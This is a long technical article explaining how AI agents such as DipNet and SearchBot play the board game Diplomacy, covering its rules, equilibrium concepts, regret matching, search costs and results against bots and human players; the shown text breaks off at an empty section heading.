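# How AI agents play Diplomacy: equilibrium search, cheaper learned substitutes, and what the agents show about deception and trust

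## The rules of Diplomacy and the game theory the agents use

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe just before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. It has no dice. Players gain ground mainly by agreeing on joint moves, but these agreements are not binding. Researchers have written programs to play the game since the 1980s, at first by coding rules by hand and, since 2019, mostly by training neural networks. The game appeals to them because players must compete and cooperate with the same people, unlike in chess, Go and two-player poker, the purely competitive games where AI had its famous successes. The strongest agents of 2020 to 2022 chose their moves by repeatedly computing approximate equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Later agents use language models to try to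 reach the same standard with much less computation. Some agents also negotiate in English, which raises the question of whether they deceive the people they play with.

### The board and the orders

The seven powers are Austria-Hungary (usually just called Austria), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces on land and sea, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. A player can keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre they hold. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three. The other 12 centres start neutral, and players usually capture them within the first few moves. After that, a player can gain centres only by taking them from other players. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. If nobody does, the surviving players can agree to a draw.

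A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and centres change hands only after the fall turn. On each turn every player secretly writes one order per unit, and then all players reveal their orders at once. The sixth edition of the rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), has four kinds of order:

- **Hold:** the unit stays where it is.
- **Move:** the unit tries to enter an adjacent province. Armies keep to land, fleets to water and coasts.
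- **Support:** the unit stays put and lends its strength to another unit's move or defence, in a province that it could have entered itself.
- **Convoy:** a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another. Several fleets in a chain can carry it further.

All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a province. An attack therefore succeeds only when it has more strength behind it than whatever opposes it. Equal forces "bounce", as players put it, and everybody stays where they were. A unit that loses its province must retreat or disband. Support is fragile: it fails if the order does not match the supported move exactly, and an enemy can usually cut it just by attacking the supporting unit, even if that attack gets nowhere. (An attack from the very province under assault is the exception. It has to dislodge the supporter to cut the support.)

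A player can also order a unit to support an ally's attack. Suppose Turkey has an army in Bulgaria, with no other unit within reach, and wants to take Rumania, a supply centre where a Russian fleet is holding. If the Turkish army attacks alone, it fails because the two sides have equal strength. If Austria orders an army in neighbouring Serbia to support the attack, Turkey has a strength of two against one, so its army enters Rumania and the Russian fleet has to retreat. Austria has used its army's whole turn to help another player take a supply centre. The sample game in the rulebook includes the same Austrian order, although a Turkish fleet also helps with that attack.

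Austria could instead promise the support but order its army in Serbia to attack Bulgaria, supported by an Austrian fleet in Greece. Turkey gives the same order as before, but without Austria's support its army fails to enter Rumania. The army is still in Bulgaria when Austria attacks with strength two, so Turkey loses the province. Players call this kind of attack on an ally a stab.

Allies can help in other ways. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of France moving from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, while Germany tries to enter Burgundy from Munich. France wins two to one unless Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, which cuts the support and makes the two armies bounce. Italy has then helped Germany without sending a unit to Burgundy. A fleet can also convoy another power's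 army. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, an English army travels from London to Tunis in a single turn because a French fleet carries it over the last stretch.

### Alliances, promises and press

Players need allies because of this arithmetic. Each starts with three or four units of equal strength and has several neighbours with about as many. A player acting alone can rarely bring more force to a province than a competent defender can, but two neighbours acting together can nearly always outmatch a third. A player who gets ahead still needs allies, since the others commonly band together against a leader to force a draw. Yet only one player can win outright, so the members of any alliance have a reason to end it at some point.

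Players have half an hour to negotiate before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one. They can talk in private and say anything they like, and even written agreements "do not bind a player". Secret, simultaneous orders make agreements even harder to rely on, because Turkey cannot make its move conditional on Austria's support and learns whether Austria kept its word only after both sets of orders are final. A betrayed player can remember the betrayal, tell the others, and behave differently next turn. Lying is so expected that it appears even in the rulebook's explanation of an unrelated rule about blocked movement, where the German units are stuck because the Russian player said he would leave Prussia and then stayed.

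This standard game, in which players negotiate privately before every move, is called full-press Diplomacy ("press" is the players' word for messages). In no-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat, players may communicate only through their moves. In public press, an intermediate form, everyone sees every message. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected 156,468 human games for training, about 105,000 with private messages and about 33,000 with none, and built an agent for the no-press game. They wanted to work out the mechanics of play before adding natural language, and most research up to 2022 took the same approach.

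No-press players can still signal through their orders. Supporting a neighbour's unit unasked is an offer of alliance, and massing units on a border is a threat. Some sites accept orders that cannot legally take effect, and players there use some of these as a code. For example, an order to convoy a unit to Switzerland, which no unit can enter, is a proposal to draw. Players can therefore cooperate without messages, but they have few ways to make explicit promises, so almost all evidence about lying comes from full-press games.

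### The size of the action space

In research on Diplomacy, an "action" is a player's complete set of orders for a turn, one for each unit. Papers often put the number of possible actions per turn between 10^21 and 10^64, but the usual explanation of what is being counted does not produce those figures.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) write in *DipLLM* that the choices per turn can exceed 10^64 because each player controls up to 34 units with around 26 possible orders each. But 26^34 is about 10^48, and 34 is the unit limit for the whole board. A player with 18 centres has already won, so one player can command at most 17 units. Paquette and colleagues made the same mistake earlier, giving 34 as the maximum for a single player.

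The range comes from Anthony and colleagues, who counted the combinations of legal orders for *all seven players together* at each movement phase of 21,831 human no-press games. The opening position, with 22 units and about ten legal orders each, allows 10^22.3 combinations. The median movement phase allows 10^45.8, and the largest allows 10^64.3. Even with all 34 units on the board, that largest figure implies about 78 legal orders per unit rather than 26. Crowded positions offer many more orders than average because each unit has more neighbours to support.

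A single player with 17 units and 26 possible orders for each has about 10^24 possible actions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that the number is often more than 10^20. If all seven players had the same number of actions, each would have around three million in the median position. An agent that chooses only its own orders therefore has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that reasons about everybody's orders at once.

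Many of these combinations have the same effect, since a support order for a move that nobody makes does nothing. But the useful ones can be very hard to find. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France looks strong, but exactly two of Austria's possible actions would dislodge a key French unit. An agent that sampled Austria's actions at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. Even on the corrected figures, no agent can compare all its options, so it first needs a way to propose a short list of sensible actions.

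### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A **policy** is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each position. Probabilities matter because players give orders simultaneously, and a player who always does the same thing in the same position is easy to anticipate. The **value** of a position to a player is the player's average final score from there if everyone follows given policies. Nobody can compute this exactly for Diplomacy, so agents use a **value function**, a learned estimate of each player's final score from a given position. An agent can then judge a move by the position it leads to, without playing the game out to the end.

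A player's **best response** is the policy that scores highest against fixed policies of the other players. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Write π for the whole set, π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i, and Vᵢ for player i's expected score. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

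Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

**Exploitability** measures how far a set of policies is from a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone. It is the amount that players could gain if each in turn switched to a best response while the others kept their policies.

A very small game shows how these ideas fit together. An attacker can strike at centre A, worth 2, or centre B, worth 1. A defender can cover only one of them. Both choose at the same time, and an attack on a covered centre earns nothing. The attacker's winnings, which are also the defender's losses, are:

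| | Defender covers A | Defender covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable here, so both players have to randomise. If the attacker always strikes A, the defender covers A. The attacker then does better at B, the defender moves to B, and the attacker goes back to A.

To find the equilibrium, let q be the probability that the defender covers A. The attacker then earns 2(1 − q) on average by striking A and q by striking B. If one of these were larger, the attacker would always strike that target and the defender would want to adjust, so at equilibrium 2(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 2/3. Now let p be the probability that the attacker strikes A. The defender loses 1 − p on average by covering A and 2p by covering B, and these are equal when p = 1/3. At equilibrium, the attacker earns 2/3 on average.

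The attacker strikes the more valuable centre only a third of the time because the defender guards it more heavily, and because the attacker must choose probabilities that the defender can't exploit.

With p = 1/3, the attacker is guaranteed average winnings of 2/3, however often the defender covers A. A best response carries no such guarantee. If the defender covers each centre half the time, the attacker's best response is to strike A every time, for an average of 1, but that policy earns 0 if the defender notices and starts covering A. Equilibrium play is safe, but it isn't designed to exploit mistakes. Against a defender who always covers B, it still earns 2/3, while a best response would earn 2.

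One turn of Diplomacy has roughly this form, but with seven players, far more actions, and a value function instead of the fixed values of 2 and 1. Agents can look for good policies in such a game through **self-play**, which means training on games among copies of themselves. If each new copy plays a best response to the last one, training can cycle, as the attacker and defender did above. Other procedures, such as regret matching, avoid this. Regret matching repeatedly shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, and in a game like the two-centre one, its average policy converges to the equilibrium.

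### From two players to seven

The attacker's guarantee holds generally in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. At equilibrium, my opponent cannot gain by changing policy, and since my opponent gains whatever I lose, no such change can hurt me. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit this guarantee with much of the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker. A program that finds an equilibrium of a balanced game by playing itself will not lose on average to anyone, including people whose style it has not encountered.

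Diplomacy is also zero-sum, in that the seven players' scores always add up to the same total, but the argument fails with more than two players. If Austria drops its support for Turkey's attack on Rumania, Turkey loses a centre it would have had, and the gain may go entirely to Russia, leaving Austria no better or worse off. An equilibrium rules out only changes that benefit the player who makes them, so it doesn't protect Turkey from a change like this. It also covers only changes that players make alone, whereas the usual danger in Diplomacy is two neighbours changing course together.

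A second difficulty is that players may follow different equilibria. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value and are interchangeable, so each side can work out its strategy without knowing which one the other has in mind. This fails with more players, as the attack on Rumania shows. Suppose Austria and Turkey both want Russia out, and each would rather see the other take Rumania than leave Russia there. Turkey can move in with Austria's support, or Austria can move in with Turkey's. Each arrangement is stable, since whoever departed from it alone would ruin the attack. But if Austria follows one and Turkey the other, either both move and all the units bounce, or both support and nobody moves. Russia then keeps Rumania, even though Austria and Turkey each played their part in an equilibrium.

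Bakhtin and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that because a support order must match the move exactly, an agent that follows one convention will do badly among players who always follow another, however well it calculates. The need to match also makes talk useful, even though nothing players say is binding. Austria and Turkey both want their orders to match, so neither has a reason to lie about who should move. Without messages they must rely on shared habits, and copies of one agent trained together can easily form habits that strangers do not share.

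Computing an equilibrium for seven players does not guarantee that an agent will do well. Regret matching also may not reach a Nash equilibrium in Diplomacy, because it is guaranteed to do so only in two-player zero-sum games and some other special cases, as Gray, Lerer and colleagues note in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). Drabent's lecture slides, *Beyond Zero-Sum*, describe how to play games that mix cooperation with competition as an open theoretical problem. Researchers therefore have to play games to find out whether equilibrium methods work in Diplomacy.

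### Scoring and testing

To compare agents they need a score for games that nobody wins, and draws are common among experienced players. Most of the research uses the **sum-of-squares score**. If player i holds Cᵢ supply centres at the end, the player's share is

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

The seven shares add up to 1, and a player who wins outright takes all of it. Squaring the centre counts favours the leader. If three survivors draw with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%, whereas a proportional split would give them 50%, 29% and 21%. The main alternative, draw-size scoring, would give each of them a third. Under that rule, an extra centre helps only if it eliminates somebody or brings the player closer to 18, so an agent trained for one system can pursue a slightly wrong goal under the other.

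Researchers usually compare two agents with a **one-against-six test**, in which one copy of the first agent plays many games against six copies of the second. If all seven were equally good, the lone agent would average a score of one seventh, about 14.3%, so a higher average means it is doing better than its opponents. Some powers are easier to play than others (in the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright twice as often as Italy), so a fair test spreads the lone agent's games across all seven powers.

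As in the careless-defender example from the two-centre game, a best response in full Diplomacy can earn more from the opponent it was designed for but lose its advantage against others. Gray and colleagues tested two agents, each playing alone against six copies of a network that imitates human players. The agent that computed a best response to the imitator on each turn scored 69.3%, and the one that computed an approximate equilibrium scored 52.7%. When the two agents played each other, a lone best-response agent scored 11.1% against six equilibrium agents, which is below par, while a lone equilibrium agent scored 17.2% against six best-response agents.

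For this reason researchers usually run the test in both directions. Even then, the lone agent can score poorly either because it plays badly or because it expects support that the other six players, who all play the same way, would never give.

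## Equilibrium search during play

The equilibrium agent in those tests is SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research in 2020. To choose a move, it first uses a neural network that imitates human players to list a few actions for each of the seven powers. It then runs a search to compute how often each power should choose each action on its list. The network is an improved version of DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues published in 2019.

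### DipNet, a network that imitates human players

DipNet learned to play by predicting the orders people gave in human games. For each position, Paquette and colleagues gave the network the board and the previous turn's orders, and adjusted it to put more probability on the orders the human player chose. When DipNet plays, it draws its orders from these predictions, without looking ahead or checking whether an attack has enough strength to succeed.

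The input has a row of numbers for each of 81 locations: the 75 provinces and six coasts, counted separately because a fleet in a province like Spain sits on one coast or the other. The numbers record the type of province, the unit there and its owner, and who holds the supply centre. A second set of rows describes the orders from the last movement turn, coded to show who helped whom. If an army in Marseilles supported an attack from Paris on Burgundy, the row for Marseilles identifies the power that gave the support, the power that received it and the power under attack. Paquette and colleagues found that one turn of orders was enough to infer the current relations between the powers. The input therefore reflects a betrayal from three turns ago only in where the units now stand.

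In the encoder, the first half of the network, each layer recalculates a location's numbers from its own and those of its neighbours. After one layer, the numbers for Burgundy reflect what is in Paris and Munich, and after two, they reflect provinces two steps away. DipNet has 16 such layers, though eight did about as well, perhaps because the most distant places on the map are eight steps apart. Each layer also adjusts its output to the season and to the power whose orders the network is predicting.

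The second half, the decoder, writes the orders one unit at a time, and each choice depends on the orders already written. Later researchers call this autoregressive factorization. If o₁, o₂, … are the orders for a player's units in position s, the probability of the whole action is

P(o₁ | s) × P(o₂ | s, o₁) × P(o₃ | s, o₁, o₂) × …

A player with 17 units then makes 17 choices among about 26 orders each, rather than one choice among all their combinations. Each choice depends on the earlier orders, which helps the network match supports with moves. To help with this matching, DipNet also places nearby units close together in the sequence, which goes roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right. A filter removes illegal orders at each step.

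DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it could see the human's orders for the earlier units. When it had to rely on its own predictions for those units, it got 47.5% of individual orders right and a player's complete action right 23.5% of the time. Support orders were harder to predict, especially late in the sequence. DipNet got 40.3% of them right for the first unit and 32.2% for the sixteenth. Without the previous turn's orders in the input, it got 25.9% right for the sixteenth unit.

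Imitation alone was enough to beat the hand-programmed bots. A lone DipNet won 74.8% of its games outright against six copies of Dumbbot, which scores provinces by a formula and picks orders based on those scores. Against six copies of Albert, the strongest hand-programmed bot, it won 28.9% of 208 games. A lone Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets.

Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve DipNet by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network toward whatever earns it reward. They had it play against itself and rewarded it for capturing centres and for its final result. In a mixed tournament its skill rating did not improve (27.4, against 28.1 for the imitator), and Anthony and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet applied reinforcement learning successfully to Diplomacy. However, the retrained version did better head-to-head in Gray and colleagues' later tests, scoring 18.9% alone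 against six imitators, while a lone imitator scored only 6.7% against six retrained copies. Self-play had apparently taught it to beat the imitator without making it a better player against a mix of agents.

It also got worse at cooperating. Paquette and colleagues counted how often a player's support for another power's unit was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. For the imitator this was 10.2% of such orders, and after reinforcement learning it was 5.3%. (People managed 7.7% in no-press games and 23.6% when they could talk in private.)

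DipNet is weak by current standards. It averaged 1.8% in a pool of agents that Xu and colleagues assembled in 2025. They still used it to generate the training games for their own agent, DipLLM.

### How SearchBot chooses a move

Gray and colleagues call their imitation network the blueprint. They trained it on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy. Paquette and colleagues had used only the moves of players who finished with at least seven centres, which makes sense for a network that is supposed to play well. A search also has to predict what losing players will do, so Gray and colleagues rated every player and kept all the orders of those with above-average ratings, including those from games they lost. They also added a value function, trained on final sum-of-squares scores. Without search, one blueprint agent playing against six DipNets scored 20.2%.

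On each turn, SearchBot goes through four steps:

1. **List candidates.** For each player, it takes the actions that the blueprint rates most likely, usually five for every unit the player has. A player with three units gets 15 candidates and one with 17 units gets 85.
2. **Define what each combination is worth.** If every player picks one candidate, the program can carry out all the orders and let the blueprint play for everybody for another two or three movement turns. It then reads the seven scores off the value function. This short simulated continuation is a **rollout**.
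3. **Search for an equilibrium.** It treats the current turn as a complete game, with the candidates as the available actions and the rollout scores as the winnings, and runs regret matching on it.
4. **Play.** It draws its own action from the resulting policy and throws away the policies it computed for the other six players. On the next turn it starts again.

SearchBot uses a sampled form of regret matching because filling in the whole table of winnings would be far too slow. In the opening position, Russia has 20 candidate actions and the other six players have 15 each, which makes about 228 million combinations. In each iteration, SearchBot draws one action for every player, then compares all of each player's candidates against the actions drawn for the other six, so it evaluates only 110 combinations per iteration in the opening position.

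### Regret matching by hand

The regret of an action is the total amount that a player would have gained so far by always choosing it, compared with what the player actually did. Write Rᵢ(a) for player i's regret for action a, πᵢ for the player's current policy, and a₋ᵢ for the actions drawn for everybody else. After each iteration, every action's regret changes by the difference between what it would have earned and what the current policy earned on average:

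Rᵢ(a) ← Rᵢ(a) + vᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) vᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ).

In the next iteration, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

πᵢ(a) = max(0, Rᵢ(a)) / Σ_b max(0, Rᵢ(b)).

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all of them with equal probability.

The two-centre game from the previous section is small enough to work through. An attacker wins 2 by striking centre A and 1 by striking centre B, if the defender is covering the other centre. Each side responds to the other's exact probabilities rather than to randomly sampled moves. The regrets are from the end of each iteration.

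| Iteration | Chance attacker strikes A | Chance defender covers A | Attacker's regrets (A, B) | Defender's regrets (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, −2.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.50, 1.00 | 0.25, −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.50, 1.00 | 0.25, −1.00 |

All regrets start at zero, so both sides choose between A and B with equal probability. Striking A would have earned the attacker 1 on average and striking B 0.5, while the even mixture earned 0.75. The attacker's regrets are therefore 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. The defender's regrets are also 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, since covering A would have lost 0.5 on average and covering B 1, while the mixture lost 0.75.

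Only A now has positive regret for either side, so in iteration 2 the attacker always strikes A and the defender always covers it. The attacker earns nothing but would have earned 1 at B, which raises its regret for B to 0.75. In iteration 3 the attacker strikes A with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25, and by iteration 4 it strikes only B. The defender changes more slowly because covering B would have lost 2 in iteration 2. That makes its regret for B so negative that it doesn't cover B again until iteration 7.

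The policies keep swinging like this, but their averages settle down. After four iterations, the attacker has struck A 44% of the time on average and the defender has covered it 88% of the time, compared with 33% and 67% at equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives the standard bound on how fast the gap must close. If the highest and lowest winnings differ by 2 and each player has two actions, the average regret after T iterations is at most 2√2/√T. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can then gain more than twice that by departing from the average policies. This limit is 0.125 after 2,048 iterations, and halving it takes four times as many iterations.

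SearchBot speeds this up by giving later iterations more weight, so early blunders count for less. It also counts the latest iteration twice. It then plays the final iteration's policy, although only the average policy has a guarantee. In the table, that would mean always striking B, which a defender who knew this could easily stop.

Gray and colleagues defend playing the final policy by arguing that opponents can't know what it is. It depends on random draws made during the search, so to opponents SearchBot's move looks like a draw from all the final policies it might have reached. They tested this by running the search 1,024 times on the opening position. A single run's final policy had an exploitability of 0.0088, and a single run's average policy had 0.00065. The average of all the runs' final policies had only 0.00038. The three policies ranked in the same order on the second turn of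 the game.

### What regret matching converges to with seven players

With more than two players, regret matching converges to a **coarse correlated equilibrium**. This is a probability distribution over *combinations* of actions, one action per player, from which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to a single fixed action while the others went on following the distribution. If a is a combination drawn from it, then for every player i and every fixed action a′ᵢ,

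E[vᵢ(a)] ≥ E[vᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator could pick a past iteration at random and tell each player to repeat their action from it. A player with no regret could not have done better with any fixed action over those iterations, which is what the equilibrium inequality requires.

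Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other distributions, because the players' choices may depend on each other. In Austria and Turkey's joint attack on Rumania, suppose again that one power moves in with the other's support. The province is worth 2 to whoever takes it and 1 to the ally who supports the attack, and both get nothing if their orders don't match. If Turkey moves with Austria's support in half of the search's iterations, and Austria moves with Turkey's in the other half, each averages 1.5. Either power would have averaged 1 by always moving and 0.5 by always supporting, so neither has any regret, and this distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

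The actual game has no mediator. If Austria and Turkey each choose an order independently from their average policies, moving half the time and supporting half the time, their orders match only half the time and each earns 0.75 on average. Either could raise its payoff to 1 by always moving, so the average policies do not form a Nash equilibrium.

Another weakness of the guarantee is that a coarse correlated equilibrium can include plainly bad moves. In an example of Gibson's, a player takes one action a quarter of the time even though another would always give exactly 1 more. The player still averages 1.25, while no fixed action would average more than 1, because the player's other moves are well coordinated with the opponent's. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) goes further, showing that specially chosen no-regret algorithms can converge quickly while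 every player makes a move in every round that is always worse than some alternative.

Regret matching does better than that worst case. Gibson proved that, with a slightly different rule for iterations in which no regret is positive, it eventually stops choosing any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The proof covers only the current policy, and the average policy can still be bad. Gibson therefore recommended playing the current policy in games with three or more players, and used regret minimisation to build the program that won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. This gives SearchBot's use of the final iteration some support from theory, in addition to the support from Gray and colleagues' own test.

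Cooperation can also slow the procedure down. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) constructed two-player games in which both players want exactly the same thing. Regret matching gets close to a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly in these games, but it can take exponentially long to approach a Nash equilibrium. As with the defender above, a good action builds up negative regret, and the player doesn't try it again until that regret becomes positive. Resetting negative regrets to zero after every iteration removes the problem in games of this type.

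Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for two players, so a better algorithm could not simply aim for one instead. Gray and colleagues measured how far from equilibrium SearchBot's policies end up in real positions. In simulated games, the average policies became steadily less exploitable as the number of iterations grew, counting only switches to other candidates. By the same measure, the blueprint's own policy was hardly better than choosing among the candidates at random.

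They also checked for the mismatch in the Rumania example by running the search twice and averaging the two sets of policies. The mixture was not much easier to exploit than either set alone, as it would have been if the runs had settled on incompatible equilibria. One plausible reason is that both runs used the same candidates and the same predictions about later turns, which may favour one arrangement over another. A person playing Austria shares neither, so the result is better evidence about games among copies of SearchBot than about games against people.

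### What the search leaves out

None of these measurements test the candidate lists themselves. The lists grow in proportion to a player's units, while the number of possible actions grows exponentially, so the search covers a smaller share of the possible actions as the game goes on and players gain units. With 17 units, SearchBot compares 85 actions out of perhaps 10^24. Gray and colleagues found endgame positions in which a rival was about to win and none of SearchBot's candidate actions could stop it.

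Andrew Goff, who has won the Diplomacy world championship three times, reviewed seven of SearchBot's games and found a missed win in one. Playing Austria, SearchBot needed St Petersburg for its eighteenth centre, and England defended the province badly for four turns in a row. An attack from Moscow would have succeeded with support from Livonia, as long as units in Prussia and Warsaw supported Livonia against an English attack. Goff thought any decent human player would have seen it. SearchBot may have missed it because this combination of four orders was not on its list of the most likely human actions, although the combination could also have been on the list and been valued incorrectly.

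Even with only two candidate actions per player, SearchBot scored far more against six DipNets than the blueprint did without search. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues added a step that looks for good actions the network has not proposed.

The search also covers only the current turn. In its rollouts, every player, including SearchBot, follows the blueprint from the next turn on. SearchBot can't plan an unusual two-turn manoeuvre, because the rollouts never include the second half. It evaluates a stab by how the imitation network responds over the next two or three turns and by the value function's estimate of the resulting position. Gray and colleagues suspected that the network was poor at predicting how people respond to an attack, because its input goes back only one turn.

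They saw a related fault in endgames. When one player was close to winning and the others had to unite, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. In one game that Goff reviewed, SearchBot played France and kept fighting Germany until another player reached 18 centres. Goff called its play "good tactics but terrible game awareness and strategy" and gave it two out of ten.

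Longer rollouts did not solve this, as performance stopped improving beyond three or four turns. Searching over the players' choices on the next turn too could help, but it would take much more computation, because each of the 228 million combinations in the opening position leads to a new position with its own lists of candidates.

The search can also abandon common human moves over small differences in estimated score, as in Gray and colleagues' worked example of the opening turn, with eight candidates per player. The blueprint gives Turkey a 62% probability of moving its Smyrna army to Constantinople and a 25% probability of moving it to Armenia, on the Russian border. After the search, the probabilities are 3% for Constantinople and 83% for Armenia. The search had estimated Turkey's final score at 13.8% with the Armenian move and 12.8% with the usual one. That difference of one percentage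 point is no more reliable than the value function, yet regret matching used it to nearly eliminate the usual move. Departing this far from human play can hurt an agent in a game where players have to guess each other's intentions, and later agents penalise the search for doing so.

### The cost of a move

SearchBot ran on one Volta graphics processor (GPU) and eight ordinary processor cores. Gray and colleagues used one group of settings for games with 24 hours per turn and a faster group for live games and matches against other bots.

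| | 24-hour turns | Live games |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per unit | 5 | 3.5 |
| Iterations of regret matching | 2,048 | 256 |
| Length of each rollout, in movement turns | 3 | 2 |
| Rollouts for the opening move | about 225,000 | about 20,000 |
| Time per move | about 20 minutes | about 2 minutes |

At five candidates per unit, the 22 units on the opening board give 110 combinations per iteration, so 2,048 iterations require 225,280 rollouts if the program reuses none of them. In each rollout, the blueprint chooses orders for seven players several times. The count rises with the number of units, so it is about 1.5 times as large when all 34 centres support a unit.

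Two or even twenty minutes per move is fast enough on a website where people take a day over each move. But a game of ten game years has 20 movement turns, so at twenty minutes per move SearchBot needs almost seven hours of GPU time to play one side. The blueprint needs only a single pass through the network for each move. This difference becomes a serious problem when researchers want to use search to produce training data, which takes many thousands of games. Even with the fastest settings they could find, Gray and colleagues needed at least a minute per move.

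### Results against bots and people

SearchBot was a large step forward for its time. It scored 51.1% alone against six DipNets and 69.3% against six copies of Albert, though it played only 25 games against Albert. Playing alone against six SearchBots, neither version of DipNet nor the blueprint reached 1%. Without search, the blueprint scored 20.2% against six DipNets, so most of the improvement came from search rather than the better network.

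Gray and colleagues then entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 no-press games on webDiplomacy, where it won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average score was 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points), compared with 14.3% for the average human. Most of these games split draws equally among the survivors, but SearchBot's value function used sum-of-squares scoring, under which the agent would have averaged 30.9%. SearchBot ranked 17th among 901 no-press players under the site's rating system, which accounts for opponents' strength.

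The agent changed slightly over the three months of games, as the researchers fixed bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network. The results also varied a lot by power. SearchBot averaged 38.0% as England and 36.8% as Germany, but 14.6% as Turkey, below the human average of 18.2% for that power. It played fewer than 20 games as each power, so much of this variation could be chance.

Goff's marks for the seven games ranged from two to ten. The highest went to a win as England, which he called the best no-press game he had seen in ages. He noticed that SearchBot tended to choose moves that gave opponents the most chances to make mistakes. Several of its successes depended on serious human errors, including a Turkish attack on Italy when England already had 15 centres.

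People who play the same agent repeatedly can look for its weaknesses. To test this, Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play alone against six copies of a bot. They played 35 games against each of three bots, five as each power. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against the blueprint, but only 5.7% against SearchBot. They always played SearchBot last, so any benefit from practice would have been greatest there.

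Gray and colleagues concluded that expert humans could not exploit SearchBot, but the experts' results differed by power. They averaged 40% in five games as France, equivalent to two outright wins, and scored zero in all 30 games as the other six powers. Five games are too few to tell whether they had found a real weakness. The experts also faced six identical agents, which coordinate unusually well because they reach compatible equilibria, and this may explain part of the low score.

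The researchers also wanted to train a network solely to beat SearchBot. This takes a huge number of games, and SearchBot was too slow to train against directly because it needed a minute or more per move. They instead recorded SearchBot playing against itself, trained a network to imitate it from those games, and trained the attacker against the imitation. The attacker learned to score at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, compared with 54% against six copies of the blueprint. The imitation was weaker than SearchBot, and Gray and colleagues thought SearchBot itself was almost certainly much harder to exploit, but its search was too slow for them to measure how much harder.

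## Training by self-play

SearchBot's search often finds better moves than its network would choose, but the network doesn't learn from them, so every search starts from the same human-like moves. Self-play training teaches the network the better moves. The agent plays whole games against copies of itself, choosing moves by a procedure that improves on the network's choices. It then trains the network to predict the improved moves and the value function to predict the scores, and uses both to play more games.

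Generating the games takes most of the computation. The program has to choose orders for all seven players in every position of every game, so the total depends mainly on how it chooses them. In 2020 Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind used a quick approximate best response that queries the value function at most 224 times per position. A year later Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook computed an approximate equilibrium instead, which can take around 90,000 queries.

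### Sampled best response

Anthony and colleagues call their training method best response policy iteration. It starts from networks that imitate human games, much as DipNet does. To choose a move for France, for example, the program first draws two complete sets of orders for the other six powers from a policy that represents the opponents. It also draws 16 candidate actions for France. It tries each candidate against both sets of orders, and France plays the one that leads to the best positions on average. If b₁, …, b_B are the sampled sets of opponents' orders, a candidate c in position s is worth

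Q(c) = (1/B) × [v(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + v(T(s, c, b_B))].

Here T gives the position after all the orders take effect, and v is France's estimated final score from that position. With B = 2 and 16 candidates, this takes 32 queries per player, or 224 for all seven.

This **sampled best response** is a crude approximation of an exact best response. It looks one turn ahead, considers a tiny share of the possible actions, and judges them by two guesses about what everybody else will do. The crudeness helps because it makes the response vary from one small random sample to the next. An exact best response is usually a single action, which opponents can learn to expect.

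In the two-centre game, the attacker's exact best response to a defender who covers each centre half the time is always to strike A. If the attacker instead responds to two sampled defences, it strikes B only when both samples place the defender at A, which happens 25% of the time. It strikes A the other 75% of the time, so it is harder to predict.

Anthony and colleagues checked this in Colonel Blotto, a game small enough for exact calculation. Players secretly divide coins among several fields, and whoever puts the most coins on a field wins it. When every player repeatedly switched to an exact best response to the latest policies, play made no progress toward equilibrium. Play got much closer to equilibrium when players used sampled best responses instead.

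### Which opponents to respond to

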